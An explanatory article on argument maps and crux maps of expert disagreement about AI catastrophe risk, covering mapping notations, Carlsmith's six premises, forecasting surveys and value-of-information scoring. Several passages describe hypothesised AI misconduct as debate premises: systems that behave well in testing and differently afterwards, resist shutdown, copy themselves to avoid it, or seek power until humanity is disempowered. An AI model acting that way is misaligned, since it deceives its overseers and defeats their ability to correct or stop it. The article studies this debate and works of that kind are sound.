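# Argument maps and crux maps of expert disagreement about AI risk, and their use in public deliberation

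## What argument maps and crux maps show

An argument map is a diagram of claims and the reasons people give for and against them. A crux map also marks which premises the parties to a dispute share and which ones cause their disagreement. Logicians, lawyers and planners have drawn argument maps for well over a century. More recently, researchers have tried to map the dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction.

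That dispute is difficult for people who have to make a decision after hearing it. A citizens' assembly, for example, is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to roughly resemble the wider population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations to a government or another public body. Suppose two well-qualified computer scientists, Adams and Brandt, address such an assembly. Adams puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 30%, and Brandt puts it at 0.5%. A gap that wide is realistic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a median forecast of 20% in a group of worried experts and 0.12% in a group made up mostly of sceptical generalist forecasters. The assembly's members can't tell from the two estimates which premise divides Adams and Brandt, so they don't know what to ask next.

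### The parts of a map

The conclusion is the claim that a speaker wants the audience to accept, and the premises are the claims that support it. An argument diagram shows each claim as a numbered point or a box, and each inference as an arrow. Reed, Walton and Macagno, in *Argument diagramming in logic, law and artificial intelligence*, use a milk advertisement as an example. The advertiser wants readers to believe that milk helps with weight loss, and gives three premises that only work together: calcium helps the body burn fat, protein builds muscle, and milk is the only drink that naturally supplies both. The diagram joins these premises (the technical word is "linked") with a bar, because if an opponent refutes one, the others no longer support the conclusion. The advertiser also cites research in which milk drinkers lost fat. That premise gets its own arrow because it would support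 the conclusion even if the others failed.

An implicit premise is one that the argument needs but the speaker left out. In the advertisement, it is that the reader wants to lose weight. The mapmaker adds it provisionally, in a dashed box, because the speaker might reject it. An objection is a reason against a claim, for example that milk can raise cholesterol and high-cholesterol food may not belong in a healthy diet. A rebuttal is a reason against the objection, such as that skimmed milk contains very little cholesterol.

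An objection can attack a conclusion or the step that leads to it, and the difference matters. Reed and colleagues take this distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. If someone infers that an object is red because it looks red, learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes their reason for thinking so, but doesn't show that the object is some other colour. Much argument about AI works this way. People who expect a catastrophe often reason from natural history, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species has tended to go badly for less intelligent ones. A critic may reply that engineers design AI systems, which never evolved a drive to compete. This reply attacks the step from animals to machines, without disputing the natural history or proving that AI is safe.

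### Four notations

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published his chart method in 1913 to help people reason about a mass of mixed evidence at trial. Squares stand for testimony, triangles for attempts to explain a fact away and for the answers to them, and circles for everything else. *Wigmore's Chart Method* (Goodwin, 2000) reproduces part of a chart about Umilian, who was on trial for murdering Jedrusik. Jedrusik had falsely accused Umilian of planning bigamy, which suggests revenge as a motive. One triangle records the reply that Umilian's wedding went ahead anyway, so his anger should have faded. Another records the answer that the two men still met every day. Further marks show how strong the chartmaker finds each step. Wigmore wrote that the chart "need not show us what our belief ought to be".

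The philosopher Stephen Toulmin focused on the step from evidence to conclusion. In his 1958 scheme, a datum (this man was born in Bermuda) supports a claim (he is British) through a warrant, the general rule that justifies the step. Backing, here the nationality law, supports the warrant, and a qualifier such as "presumably" indicates the strength of the claim. Toulmin used "rebuttal" for the exceptional conditions that would defeat the claim, which is not quite the usual sense. His scheme is useful for debates about AI because many of them concern an unstated warrant, such as the rule that the history of past technologies is a guide to this one.

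The design theorist Horst Rittel and his colleague Werner Kunz designed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, to support political decision processes. Their abstract, which the CogNexus Institute reproduces in *Horst Rittel's Legacy*, mentions three manual versions that government agencies were trying out. Rittel and Douglas Noble set out the elements in *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988): an issue is a question, positions are the possible answers, and arguments support or oppose a position or another argument. New issues that come up along the way are handled the same way. The format is easy to learn, but, as *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991) pointed out, IBIS does not represent how one issue depends on another. "Can developers control advanced AI?" and "Should the state license its development?" would appear as two separate issues, with no line to show that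 the answer about licensing depends on the answer about control.

Dung (1995) reduced argument maps to dots and arrows so that a computer could work with them. Each dot is a whole argument, and an arrow from one dot to another is an attack. The guiding principle is that whoever has the last word wins. *Reasoning by Cases in Structured Argumentation* (2017) says that a set of arguments defends an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. In a small graph from *Preferred extensions as stable models* (2008), argument a attacks b and b attacks c. Nothing attacks a, so a stands. Because a attacks b, b falls and c is defended, so c stands too. The most cautious version of the procedure starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds whatever they defend, and repeats until there is nothing more to add. If two arguments attack only each other and nothing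 else attacks either, it accepts neither. The assembly was in roughly this position after hearing Adams and Brandt. Dung's graphs also leave out the internal structure of each argument, so they can't show which premise is at fault.

No notation suits every purpose. Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022), in *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, go further and argue that a moderately complex text has no single underlying structure for the analyst to find. They would judge a map by whether it suits the task. A map for finding where two experts disagree has to show individual premises and how they depend on one another, which plain IBIS and Dung's graphs do not.

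### What a crux is

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question, which forecasters call the ultimate question. One ultimate question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100.

This use of "crux" owes much to "double crux", a conversation method from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that runs reasoning workshops. Sabien (2017) described the method in *Double crux*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Two people disagree about a statement A, such as that schools should require uniforms. They look for a statement B on which they also disagree, and which matters enough that changing their mind about B would change each person's mind about A. In the uniforms case, B might be that uniforms blur class distinctions between pupils. The partners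 first define their terms and pick a specific test case. Each then lists cruxes alone, they compare lists, and each imagines being wrong about B and checks whether that would change their mind about A. If B is still too vague to test, they look for a C underneath it. The method succeeds when they agree on the if-then statement linking B to A, even if nobody yet knows whether B is true. In a handbook chapter also called *Double Crux*, Sabien acknowledges that the method had not yet been formally studied. It also depends on good faith and some patience from both partners, which an expert with an audience may lack. A crux map is meant to give bystanders some of the same benefit.

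People looking for cruxes often confuse three things. One is a disputed premise. Adams and Brandt might disagree about whether AI will put millions out of work by 2030, but if neither would revise their odds of catastrophe on learning the answer, the question is not a crux for them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that near-term economic effects, a popular topic of debate, did not look like a strong crux.

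An expert's conclusion can depend on a premise that nobody disputes. Adams and Brandt might both accept that AI will become far more capable. Adams's case might fail if progress stalled, but this shared premise doesn't explain why the two reach different conclusions. To explain their disagreement, a mapmaker needs premises that they dispute and that would change at least one expert's conclusion if false.

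The last is an alarming but very unlikely event. If an AI system seized a national power grid and fought off every attempt to switch it off, Brandt might raise her estimate from 0.5% to 40%. But if she gives that event a one in ten thousand chance, the expected change in her estimate, averaged over both outcomes, is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A duller question with even odds, such as whether the major powers will sign an inspection treaty by 2030, can have a larger expected effect. If a treaty would lower her estimate to 0.2% and no treaty would raise it to 0.8%, her estimate will change by 0.3 points either way. The treaty question is therefore the better crux, which is why the forecasting studies weight each change of mind by how likely the answer is.

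### Five types of premise

Once a mapmaker has found the premises that divide two people, it helps to classify each one, because the type of claim determines what could settle it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) use software to extract premises from podcast interviews and sort the premises into five types.

Testing a premise about a current fact, such as how often today's AI systems deceive their testers, requires data, while testing a forecast requires waiting to see whether it comes true. This difference matters a great deal to an assembly, although Koçak and colleagues treat the two as the same kind of belief in different tenses. A forecast about 2100 will resolve long after the assembly ends, so its members need indicators they can check sooner. A causal premise, such as the claim that training a system to complete tasks also teaches it to resist shutdown, requires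 a test of the mechanism. Researchers can run such tests now, but the results apply to future systems only if those systems work in a similar way.

Definitions and values need different treatment. Adams may count it as a catastrophe if people survive but no longer decide their own future, while Brandt counts only mass death. No experiment can settle that difference, so the two should agree on a meaning or use separate words. An evaluative premise states what is desirable or how much it matters, such as how much present benefit society should give up to reduce a small chance of extinction. People who disagree about such a premise have to negotiate or look for a policy they can both accept. Speakers often leave definitions and values unstated, presumably because they think them obvious, so listeners are most likely to miss these premises.

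### A small map, worked through

Here is Adams's argument as five premises.

1. "Catastrophe" includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, even if people survive. (definition)
2. Nobody can yet check reliably what goals a trained AI system has. (current fact)
3. By 2100, AI will outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. (forecast)
4. Training AI to succeed at hard tasks tends to give it goals that it can pursue better with humans out of the way. (cause)
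5. Companies and governments will fail to stop such a system in time. (forecast)

The conclusion is that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. It follows only from all the premises together.

Brandt accepts the first three premises. She objects to premise 4, arguing that developers test their systems and discard the ones that misbehave, so training favours obedience. She also objects to premise 5, arguing that smaller accidents would come first and provoke a clampdown. Adams responds to her objection to premise 4 that a capable system could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. The map connects this rebuttal to premise 2, which Brandt accepts. If nobody can check a system's goals, good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence than her objection requires. An assembly member could use the map to raise this point with her.

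A hypothetical example shows how the two disputed premises combine. Suppose the first three premises are certain and catastrophe cannot happen any other way. Adams gives premise 4 a 60% chance and, if it holds, premise 5 a 50% chance, so Adams's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Brandt gives them 5% and 10%, so her estimate is 0.5%. If an experiment proved premise 4 false, both estimates would fall to zero and the dispute would end. If it proved premise 4 true, Adams's estimate would rise to 50% and Brandt's to 10%, so evidence on a real crux can widen a gap, in this case from 29.5 to 40 percentage points. Adams would drop the conclusion if either premise were refuted, while Brandt would need to change her mind about both before she thought a catastrophe likely.

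The map omits a premise about how much risk is acceptable. Its five premises lead to a forecast, but an assembly needs this further premise to recommend anything. Experts with very different forecasts may still nearly agree on it. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, one sceptic called a 1% risk high, and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance.

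A facilitator could instead have put the session into two columns. The "for" column would list the points that AI is improving fast, that nobody can read its goals, and that governments are slow. The "against" column would list the points that developers test their systems, that accidents would bring a clampdown, and that AI may cure diseases. These columns would not show that Brandt agrees with Adams's first two points, or that Adams's argument needs all three. The point about curing diseases bears on whether the risk is worth running, not on how likely a catastrophe is. A list also encourages people to count the points on each side. Sabien describes debaters who bury their one true crux among eleven supporting points so that opponents waste their time on the other ten, and a two-column list would give all eleven equal prominence.

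### Argument maps and opinion maps

Opinion maps look similar, but they group people by their opinions. In Polis, the best-known tool for making them, participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's, and the software groups people whose votes are alike. Unlike an argument map, the display can reveal which camps exist in a large population and which statements win support across all of them. However, it doesn't show people's reasons. Two people who both reject the statement "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100" have cast the same vote, even if one thinks the technology will stall and the other trusts governments to step in.

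Hahn and colleagues propose combining an argument map with a poll of experts. Scientists would first map the arguments on a contested question without grading them. A broad sample of researchers in the field would then rate the strength of each argument and their confidence in each competing theory. The poll would be modelled on one that the University of Chicago's business school runs among economists. Policymakers would receive both the map and the poll results.

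## Maps that analysts compiled from the published debate

The map of Adams and Brandt had five premises and two speakers, but the published debate about intelligent machines involves hundreds of authors in several disciplines, many of whom never answered each other directly. Anyone who maps it has to decide what to read, what to leave out and who disagrees with whom.

### "Can computers think?"

The largest project of this kind mapped the philosophical debate over whether machines can think. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Between 1992 and 1997, Robert Horn, a visiting scholar at Stanford University, and a small team read more than 400 articles and books from the debate that followed and extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors. The arguments filled seven wall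 charts and were grouped into 77 "regions", each built around a question such as "Can computers be creative?" Yoshimi, a member of the team, reports these figures in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004).

Each box on the charts summarises one argument. Links labelled "supported by", "disputed by" or "interpreted as" connect the boxes, the last marking a place where one disputant recast another's claim. Some general positions attract many critics although hardly anyone has stated them in print. The team put these in "focus boxes" without an author so that the criticisms could be linked to them. Horn (1998) warned in a conference paper, *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, that the link labels are loose. "Disputed by" can mean a flat contradiction, a counterexample or a complaint about emphasis. Readers can follow who answered whom, but running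 Dung's procedure on the charts by computer would not give a trustworthy result.

Horn lists eleven criteria for including an argument. The team accepted only published arguments, preferred the earliest or best-known version, and recorded what authors had published even if they had since changed their minds in private. It left out asides, repetition, nitpicking, personal attacks and the most difficult formal work. It also left out tentative arguments, on the grounds that a cartographer rarely draws a mountain that "may exist". Most of these rules keep the charts readable, but excluding tentative arguments makes the experts look more certain than they were.

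Yoshimi later turned the team's working habits into a theory of how debates are structured. He defines one argument as disputing another if its conclusion negates a statement in the target, it is relevant to the target, and its author meant it as a reply. He accepts that these conditions are strong evidence of a dispute but don't quite guarantee one. To check relevance, the mapmaker turns the target into a question. Suppose someone argues that computers can think if they pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, and a critic replies that computers can't think because they can't be creative. The target becomes "Can computers that pass the Turing test think?" The critic hasn't answered that question, so the reply belongs elsewhere on the map, even though it sounds like a rebuttal.

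A chain of such replies is a thread, and all the threads from one root argument make up a debate. Yoshimi found that threads rarely exceed five or six moves, because the replies drift off the point. He saw no practical limit on a debate's "spread", the number of arguments that directly attack its root, and had seen it pass ten or twenty. Arguments that support each other form a position, such as utilitarianism. The parts of a position that critics have engaged with are its "front".

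These measures are useful for seeing which claims attract the most criticism, but they don't show which disputes are cruxes. Critics may focus on a claim because it is famous or badly worded, and authors seldom state what they would conclude if they lost the argument over it.

People who used the charts liked them. Horn quotes a graduate student in the philosophy of mind who thought they would have saved 500 hours in the first year. *Using Argumentation Analysis to Examine History and Status of a Major Debate* (Horn, Yoshimi and Deering, 1997) reports that professors and students tried an unfinished version, with almost 600 claims from about 300 sources, and could engage with the issues in new ways. *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates* (Saygin, 2001) explains why readers need such charts. Someone writing about the Turing test has to work out who said what to whom from fifty years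 of scattered papers. Much of this testimony was passed on by the mapmakers, and none of it compares students who had the charts with students who did not. Horn also reports a frustration, which was that the team gave no verdict and many students and scholars asked what the answer was.

### Three maps of AI risk

Cottier and Shah (2019) started from the cruxes in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. They drew their diagram to help researchers in the field find out where they disagree about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do reliably what its overseer intends. The central boxes are hypotheses, phrased as questions. One is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental tasks, will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" run from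 the hypotheses to other hypotheses, catastrophe scenarios and research programmes. An arrow means that an answer gives the next box some support without proving it.

Someone who answers yes to the question about agents has more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction and to demand something close to mathematical proof that a system is safe. Someone who instead expects a large collection of specialised AI services has less reason for either, and may prefer to correct mistakes along the way. A reader can therefore see what else would have to change if one answer changed, which Horn's charts were not designed to show.

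Cottier and Shah left out premises that they thought important but uncontroversial among safety researchers, such as orthogonality, the thesis that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and the premise that people will deploy AI where a failure could be catastrophic. A sceptic who rejects either premise won't find that objection on the diagram. A commenter pointed out that the diagram also omits deliberate misuse and non-technical questions, such as whether AI developers will be careful by default. Brandt's case against Adams rests on that sort of question, which one of the mapmakers agreed was a real crux. Another commenter asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to people being outcompeted economically. The mapmaker hadn't written down the reason in detail a few months earlier and could only reconstruct it, and added that a different arrow had not fitted the diagram's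 "clutter budget".

A larger team then expanded the diagram into a software model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) covers analogies and prior beliefs about AI, possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of progress, the usefulness of safety research, and ways people could lose control of AI. It also covers mesa-optimisation, the possibility that a training process produces a system with its own aims. Natural selection similarly produced humans, who pursue pleasure even at the expense of reproduction. Each node is an uncertain quantity or a module that opens into a smaller map. An arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change the probability of B, whether or not A causes B. For example, learning whether advanced AI will be an agent should change the probability that it would try to redesign itself. That should change estimates of how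 fast its abilities could grow, and therefore of how likely a catastrophe is.

The arrows are defined this way so that software can do the arithmetic. Users would enter their own or an expert's probabilities, and the program would draw random values for the uncertain inputs many times and count how often catastrophe follows. A user could then set one node to "yes", then to "no", and see how much the result changes. This is close to a numerical test for whether the node is a crux. The team built an initial version that can take such numbers, but collecting estimates from experts was still mostly a plan when the team began presenting the model. Editing the full model also required an expensive software licence. So far the project has mainly produced a map of which questions bear on which others, with little indication of how strongly.

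AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, chose a much simpler format for its ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. Each node is a whole line of reasoning. Several concern AI systems that pursue bad goals, form a kind of second intelligent species, outthink the people in charge, or outpace them. Others concern destructive tools that AI might help to invent, systems too opaque to trust, competition among many actors, and people who would use great power to impose a future that others find catastrophic. The last two are based on the size of AI's likely impact and the fact that many experts are worried. Each argument links only to selected counterarguments and to people who have discussed it favourably. The counterargument about destructive tools, for instance, is that technologies capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI.

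AI Impacts acknowledges that the ten arguments often rely on the same scenarios or evidence, but it doesn't link them to show where they overlap. A reader who is persuaded by the arguments about bad goals, a second species and loss of control may have been persuaded by three versions of the same reason to worry. The group invited readers to vote on whether each argument was compelling, and adding up those votes would count the shared evidence more than once.

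In such a list, sceptics appear only as people giving replies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, think that academic writers have neglected the sceptical case, which its advocates mostly make in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts. A mapmaker who relies on scholarly literature will tend to neglect it too. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three popular sceptical arguments as premises and conclusions. One is the "Distraction Argument", whose first premise is that talk about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to draft laws for future systems. The next step is that, if such talk has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

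Swoboda and colleagues doubt the causal claim about investment. They think the arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of both the worry and the nearly eightfold rise in funding for generative AI from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They were not trying to reproduce any particular critic's reasoning, so some sceptics may not recognise their own view in the result. The Distraction Argument concerns where attention should go, and someone could accept it while putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%, so it doesn't fit on a map whose only ultimate question is how likely a catastrophe is.

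### Carlsmith's six premises and their reviewers

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability. The argument concerns systems with advanced capabilities that make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He estimated each probability assuming that the earlier premises were true, so the chance that all six hold is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. He raised his overall estimate a year later.

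Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of the report to give their own numbers, and published twelve of the reviews. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, generalists with a strong measured record of predicting events. Carlsmith (2023) compares their median answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

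| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Lowest and highest reviewer | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building such systems becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
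| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and cause at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

(Below the timelines row, the ranges for individual premises leave out Nate Soares, who merged several of them. The range for the last premise also leaves out an anonymous reviewer who may have misread it.)

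This is a crux map in the form of a table. Because the total is a product, the ratio between two people's answers on a premise measures how much that premise contributes to their disagreement. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, ended at 30%, and Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, ended at 0.4%, a ratio of about 74. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5, disempowerment 2.7, timelines 2.2, high-impact failures 1.8, the final premise 1.3 and incentives 1.1. In a short discussion, the two should therefore start with alignment difficulty and could skip incentives.

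Across all the reviewers, estimates also differ most on alignment difficulty, where the highest is 800 times the lowest, and on disempowerment, where it is at least 190 times the lowest. Much of this spread comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave those premises 0.1% and 0.5%. Without Thorstad and an anonymous computer scientist who put disempowerment far below 1%, both gaps shrink to about fivefold, and the reviewers differ most on timelines and high-impact failures, at about tenfold each. With only a dozen people, one unusual reviewer can change which premise looks like the main crux.

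People can reach the same overall estimate while disagreeing sharply about the premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failures if people built systems that met the earlier premises. The engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two premises.

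The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises and much less worried on the last three. They mostly accepted that powerful systems will arrive and be hard to align, but doubted that failures would grow into a permanent loss of control. They gave 1% when asked the overall question directly, while their medians for the individual premises multiply to about 0.2%. Some reviewers objected that a long chain of premises pushes estimates down. Definitions mattered too, since the same forecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. Carlsmith accepts that the two thresholds differ but leaves open whether the difference justifies the gap.

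The written reviews did not change Carlsmith's views much. He and the superforecasters were 55 percentage points apart on the last premise, but he sees it as largely a matter of ethics, which made him less inclined to defer to their record. He also suspects that much of the disagreement comes from how much weight people give each consideration rather than from which ones they have noticed. If he is right, both sides could accept a complete diagram of boxes and arrows that still left out the cause of their disagreement. The probabilities in his table do show which premises they disagree on, though they don't explain why.

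### A survey as a check

The people who compiled these maps knew the debate about AI risk well. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a wider group. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

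Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. They were split on whether people overstate catastrophic risks (43% agreed), whether AGI is too far away to worry about (42%), whether we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves (35%), and whether advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control (51%). A mapmaker could therefore look for cruxes in the questions about control. They could treat the view that some concern is warranted as common ground, at least among people willing to answer such a survey.

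Answers to those questions were correlated. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that misbehaving systems can be switched off. Those who expected AI to have self-preservation drives tended to think concern about catastrophe is justified. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The pattern fits Cottier and Shah's judgement that the question about agents is a strong crux, but it doesn't establish which belief comes first. Some people may conclude that AI is safe because it is a tool, while others may dismiss the risk first and then find the tool view appealing.

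The survey also found that many respondents were unfamiliar with concepts the maps use. Many arguments on the maps depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field's abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but the detailed results give 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Even for "the AI alignment problem", 33% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. If a third of machine-learning specialists know no more than the name of the field that Cottier and Shah mapped, a lay reader will need much more explanation than the boxes on their map provide.

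Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, which could partly explain the correlation. When Field gave respondents one of four short texts, including a summary of alignment concerns by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, their opinions barely changed, although a few minutes' reading is a limited test.

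### Adding a vote to the map

Hahn and colleagues propose an eight-step process that would give policymakers both a map of the arguments and a poll of researchers. Field's respondents voted on statements without seeing the arguments for them, and Horn's readers had no poll results to consult. Under the proposal, contributors identify the relevant papers, mark the arguments in each, convert them to a machine-readable format, and join them into one map wherever papers share a claim. The leading proponents of the rival theories then check the map and can ask for corrections or additions. If Cottier and Shah's diagram had gone through such a check, a sceptic could have objected to its missing premises. The organisers then poll researchers, who can add comments, and publish the results alongside the map, with individual responses open to inspection.

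The steps are ordered so that the leading experts in the dispute correct the map, but their votes don't dominate the poll. Hahn and colleagues argue that even well-meaning experts struggle to give an even-handed account of a debate they have taken part in, and that the wider scientific community eventually settles such debates.

For the pilot, Hahn and colleagues chose four psychology papers on whether people understand risks better as frequencies, such as 40 out of 100, than as probabilities: the paper that began the debate, an experimental challenge, a conceptual challenge and a review of the evidence. Each analyst mapped the founding paper alone before they compared results and tried to agree. Each then mapped one of the remaining papers, and they merged the maps. They kept to the original wording, because paraphrase adds interpretation, and preferred a general "supports" link over finer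 categories. The hardest choice was how much detail to include. An experiment's conclusion depends on its design, data and statistics, but they left these out unless another author had challenged them. They also had to change the software to handle citations, since a reference can be evidence for a claim or a pointer to the claim itself.

The pilot showed that four people who designed the method could collect papers and build a joint map with existing tools. It did not test whether a large group of volunteers could do the same, whether rival researchers would approve the map, whether others would vote, or whether a policymaker would understand the result. On AI risk, who votes could decide the outcome. In Field's survey, academics averaged 2.9 on a five-point scale when asked whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while safety researchers averaged 1.3. The survey included about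 ten safety researchers at most.

### Kialo and Debategraph

Two public websites already let volunteers build maps of arguments. Kialo, which launched in 2017, arranges each debate as a tree, with claims for and against a thesis placed beneath it and each claim branching in the same way. Registered users suggest claims of up to 500 characters and rate how much each one affects the claim above it, and moderators keep the tree organized. Debategraph, which dates from 2008 and has had some official users, is a graph in which an idea can connect to any number of others. It shows one idea and its neighbours at a time to keep large debates readable.

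Kialo has attracted far more people. In July 2023 it reported more than 18,000 public debates and 720,000 claims, whereas Hahn and colleagues note that few argument-mapping systems have reached audiences even in the thousands. They think that to reach so many people, Kialo simplified the structure of arguments until very little flexibility was left. In the dispute between Adams and Brandt, the premise that nobody can check an AI system's goals supports Adams's conclusion and also helps to answer Brandt's point about testing. On Debategraph, one box can have both links, but in a Kialo tree the premise sits under one parent, and a moderator has to link or copy it to the other place. Kialo does help with the search for cruxes by letting readers compare how supporters and opponents of a thesis rated the same claim. A large difference suggests where to look, although a disputed claim need not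 be a crux.

Debategraph's *Can computers think?* announced that, with Horn's blessing, the site had rebuilt the wall charts of the AI debate online and opened them to anyone who wanted to add or revise arguments. The printed charts had taken a small team years to make and could not include later arguments. The first comment on the announcement came from a self-described "hardline Wittgensteinian", a follower of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who traced many philosophical problems to confusions about language. The commenter found virtually every box on the map confused. Debategraph's representative replied that the confusion might lie in the debate itself or in the map's depiction of it, and that open editing could correct either over time. Editing can fix a badly worded box, but it is less obvious how it could accommodate someone who thinks the root question makes little sense, since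 every other box depends on that question.

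## How the strength of a crux is measured

The maps drawn from the published debate mostly show which claims experts dispute, and give little idea of how much an answer would change anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, measures this with two scores. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects their view on the ultimate question to change after learning the answer to a crux. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer together, or further apart, two people can expect their views to be after learning it. Rosenberg and colleagues used both scores to rank the questions produced by worried experts and sceptical forecasters in an eight-week study.

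### Value of information

Let U be the ultimate question and C the candidate crux. The calculation needs four probabilities. P(U) is a person's current estimate of the probability that the answer to U is yes, and P(C) is their current estimate of the probability that C is true. P(U|C), read as "the probability of U given C", is what their estimate for U would be if C turned out to be true, and P(U|not C) is what it would be if C turned out to be false.

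FRI asked people for the first three probabilities and calculated the fourth. In the report's example, a forecaster gives U a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would put U at 28% if it did. The "yes" case therefore contributes 0.35 × 28, or 9.8, of her 20 percentage points. The "no" case, which has a 65% chance, must contribute the other 10.2, so her estimate of U in that case must be 10.2 ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%.

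FRI used logarithms rather than the simplest score, which would average the two changes in percentage points. Many of its forecasters had very low estimates, and it thinks a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The method builds on a standard way of grading forecasts, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. If U happens, someone who said 28% scores higher than someone who said 20% by log(28 ÷ 20), which is 0.1461 in base 10. If U doesn't happen, the first person gave 72% to the right outcome and the second gave 80%, so the first scores 0.0458 lower. If 28% is the correct figure, someone who says 28% scores higher on average by 0.28 × 0.1461 − 0.72 × 0.0458, or about 0.008.

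Statisticians call this average advantage the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new estimate from the old one. In general:

D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

VOI takes the divergence after each possible answer and weights it by the chance of that answer:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

For the forecaster at 20%, the divergence is 0.00797 after a yes and 0.00267 after a no. Her VOI is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

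To put that number, 0.0045, in context, FRI divides it by the highest score any question could get. That score would come from asking U itself of an oracle who is never wrong. The oracle has a 20% chance of saying yes, which would raise her estimate to 100%, a divergence of log(1 ÷ 0.2), or 0.699. The oracle has an 80% chance of saying no, which would lower it to zero, a divergence of log(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.097. The weighted average is 0.217, so the example question scores 2.08% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues present it as a relatively strong question despite the low percentage.

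McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, point out that the maximum equals the entropy of U, the usual measure of how uncertain someone is. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define VOI as the expected fall in entropy, which gives the same result. (They use base-2 logarithms, which multiplies every score by about 3.3 but doesn't change the percentages.) "Expected" means that the forecaster's uncertainty falls on average over both answers, though one answer can raise it. A yes would take her from 20% to 28%, closer to even odds, so she would be less certain than before.

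A question scores zero, however important it sounds, if its answer wouldn't change someone's estimate. In *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's published data and code from the study, a sceptic with the alias Eve put U at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance of a "yes" answer to a question about costly, harmful cyberattacks, and would have stayed at 3% if the answer was yes.

Other measures can rank the same questions differently. FRI rejected the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the crux is if U happens with how probable it is if U doesn't. As Dai and colleagues explain, that ratio ignores how likely the crux is overall.

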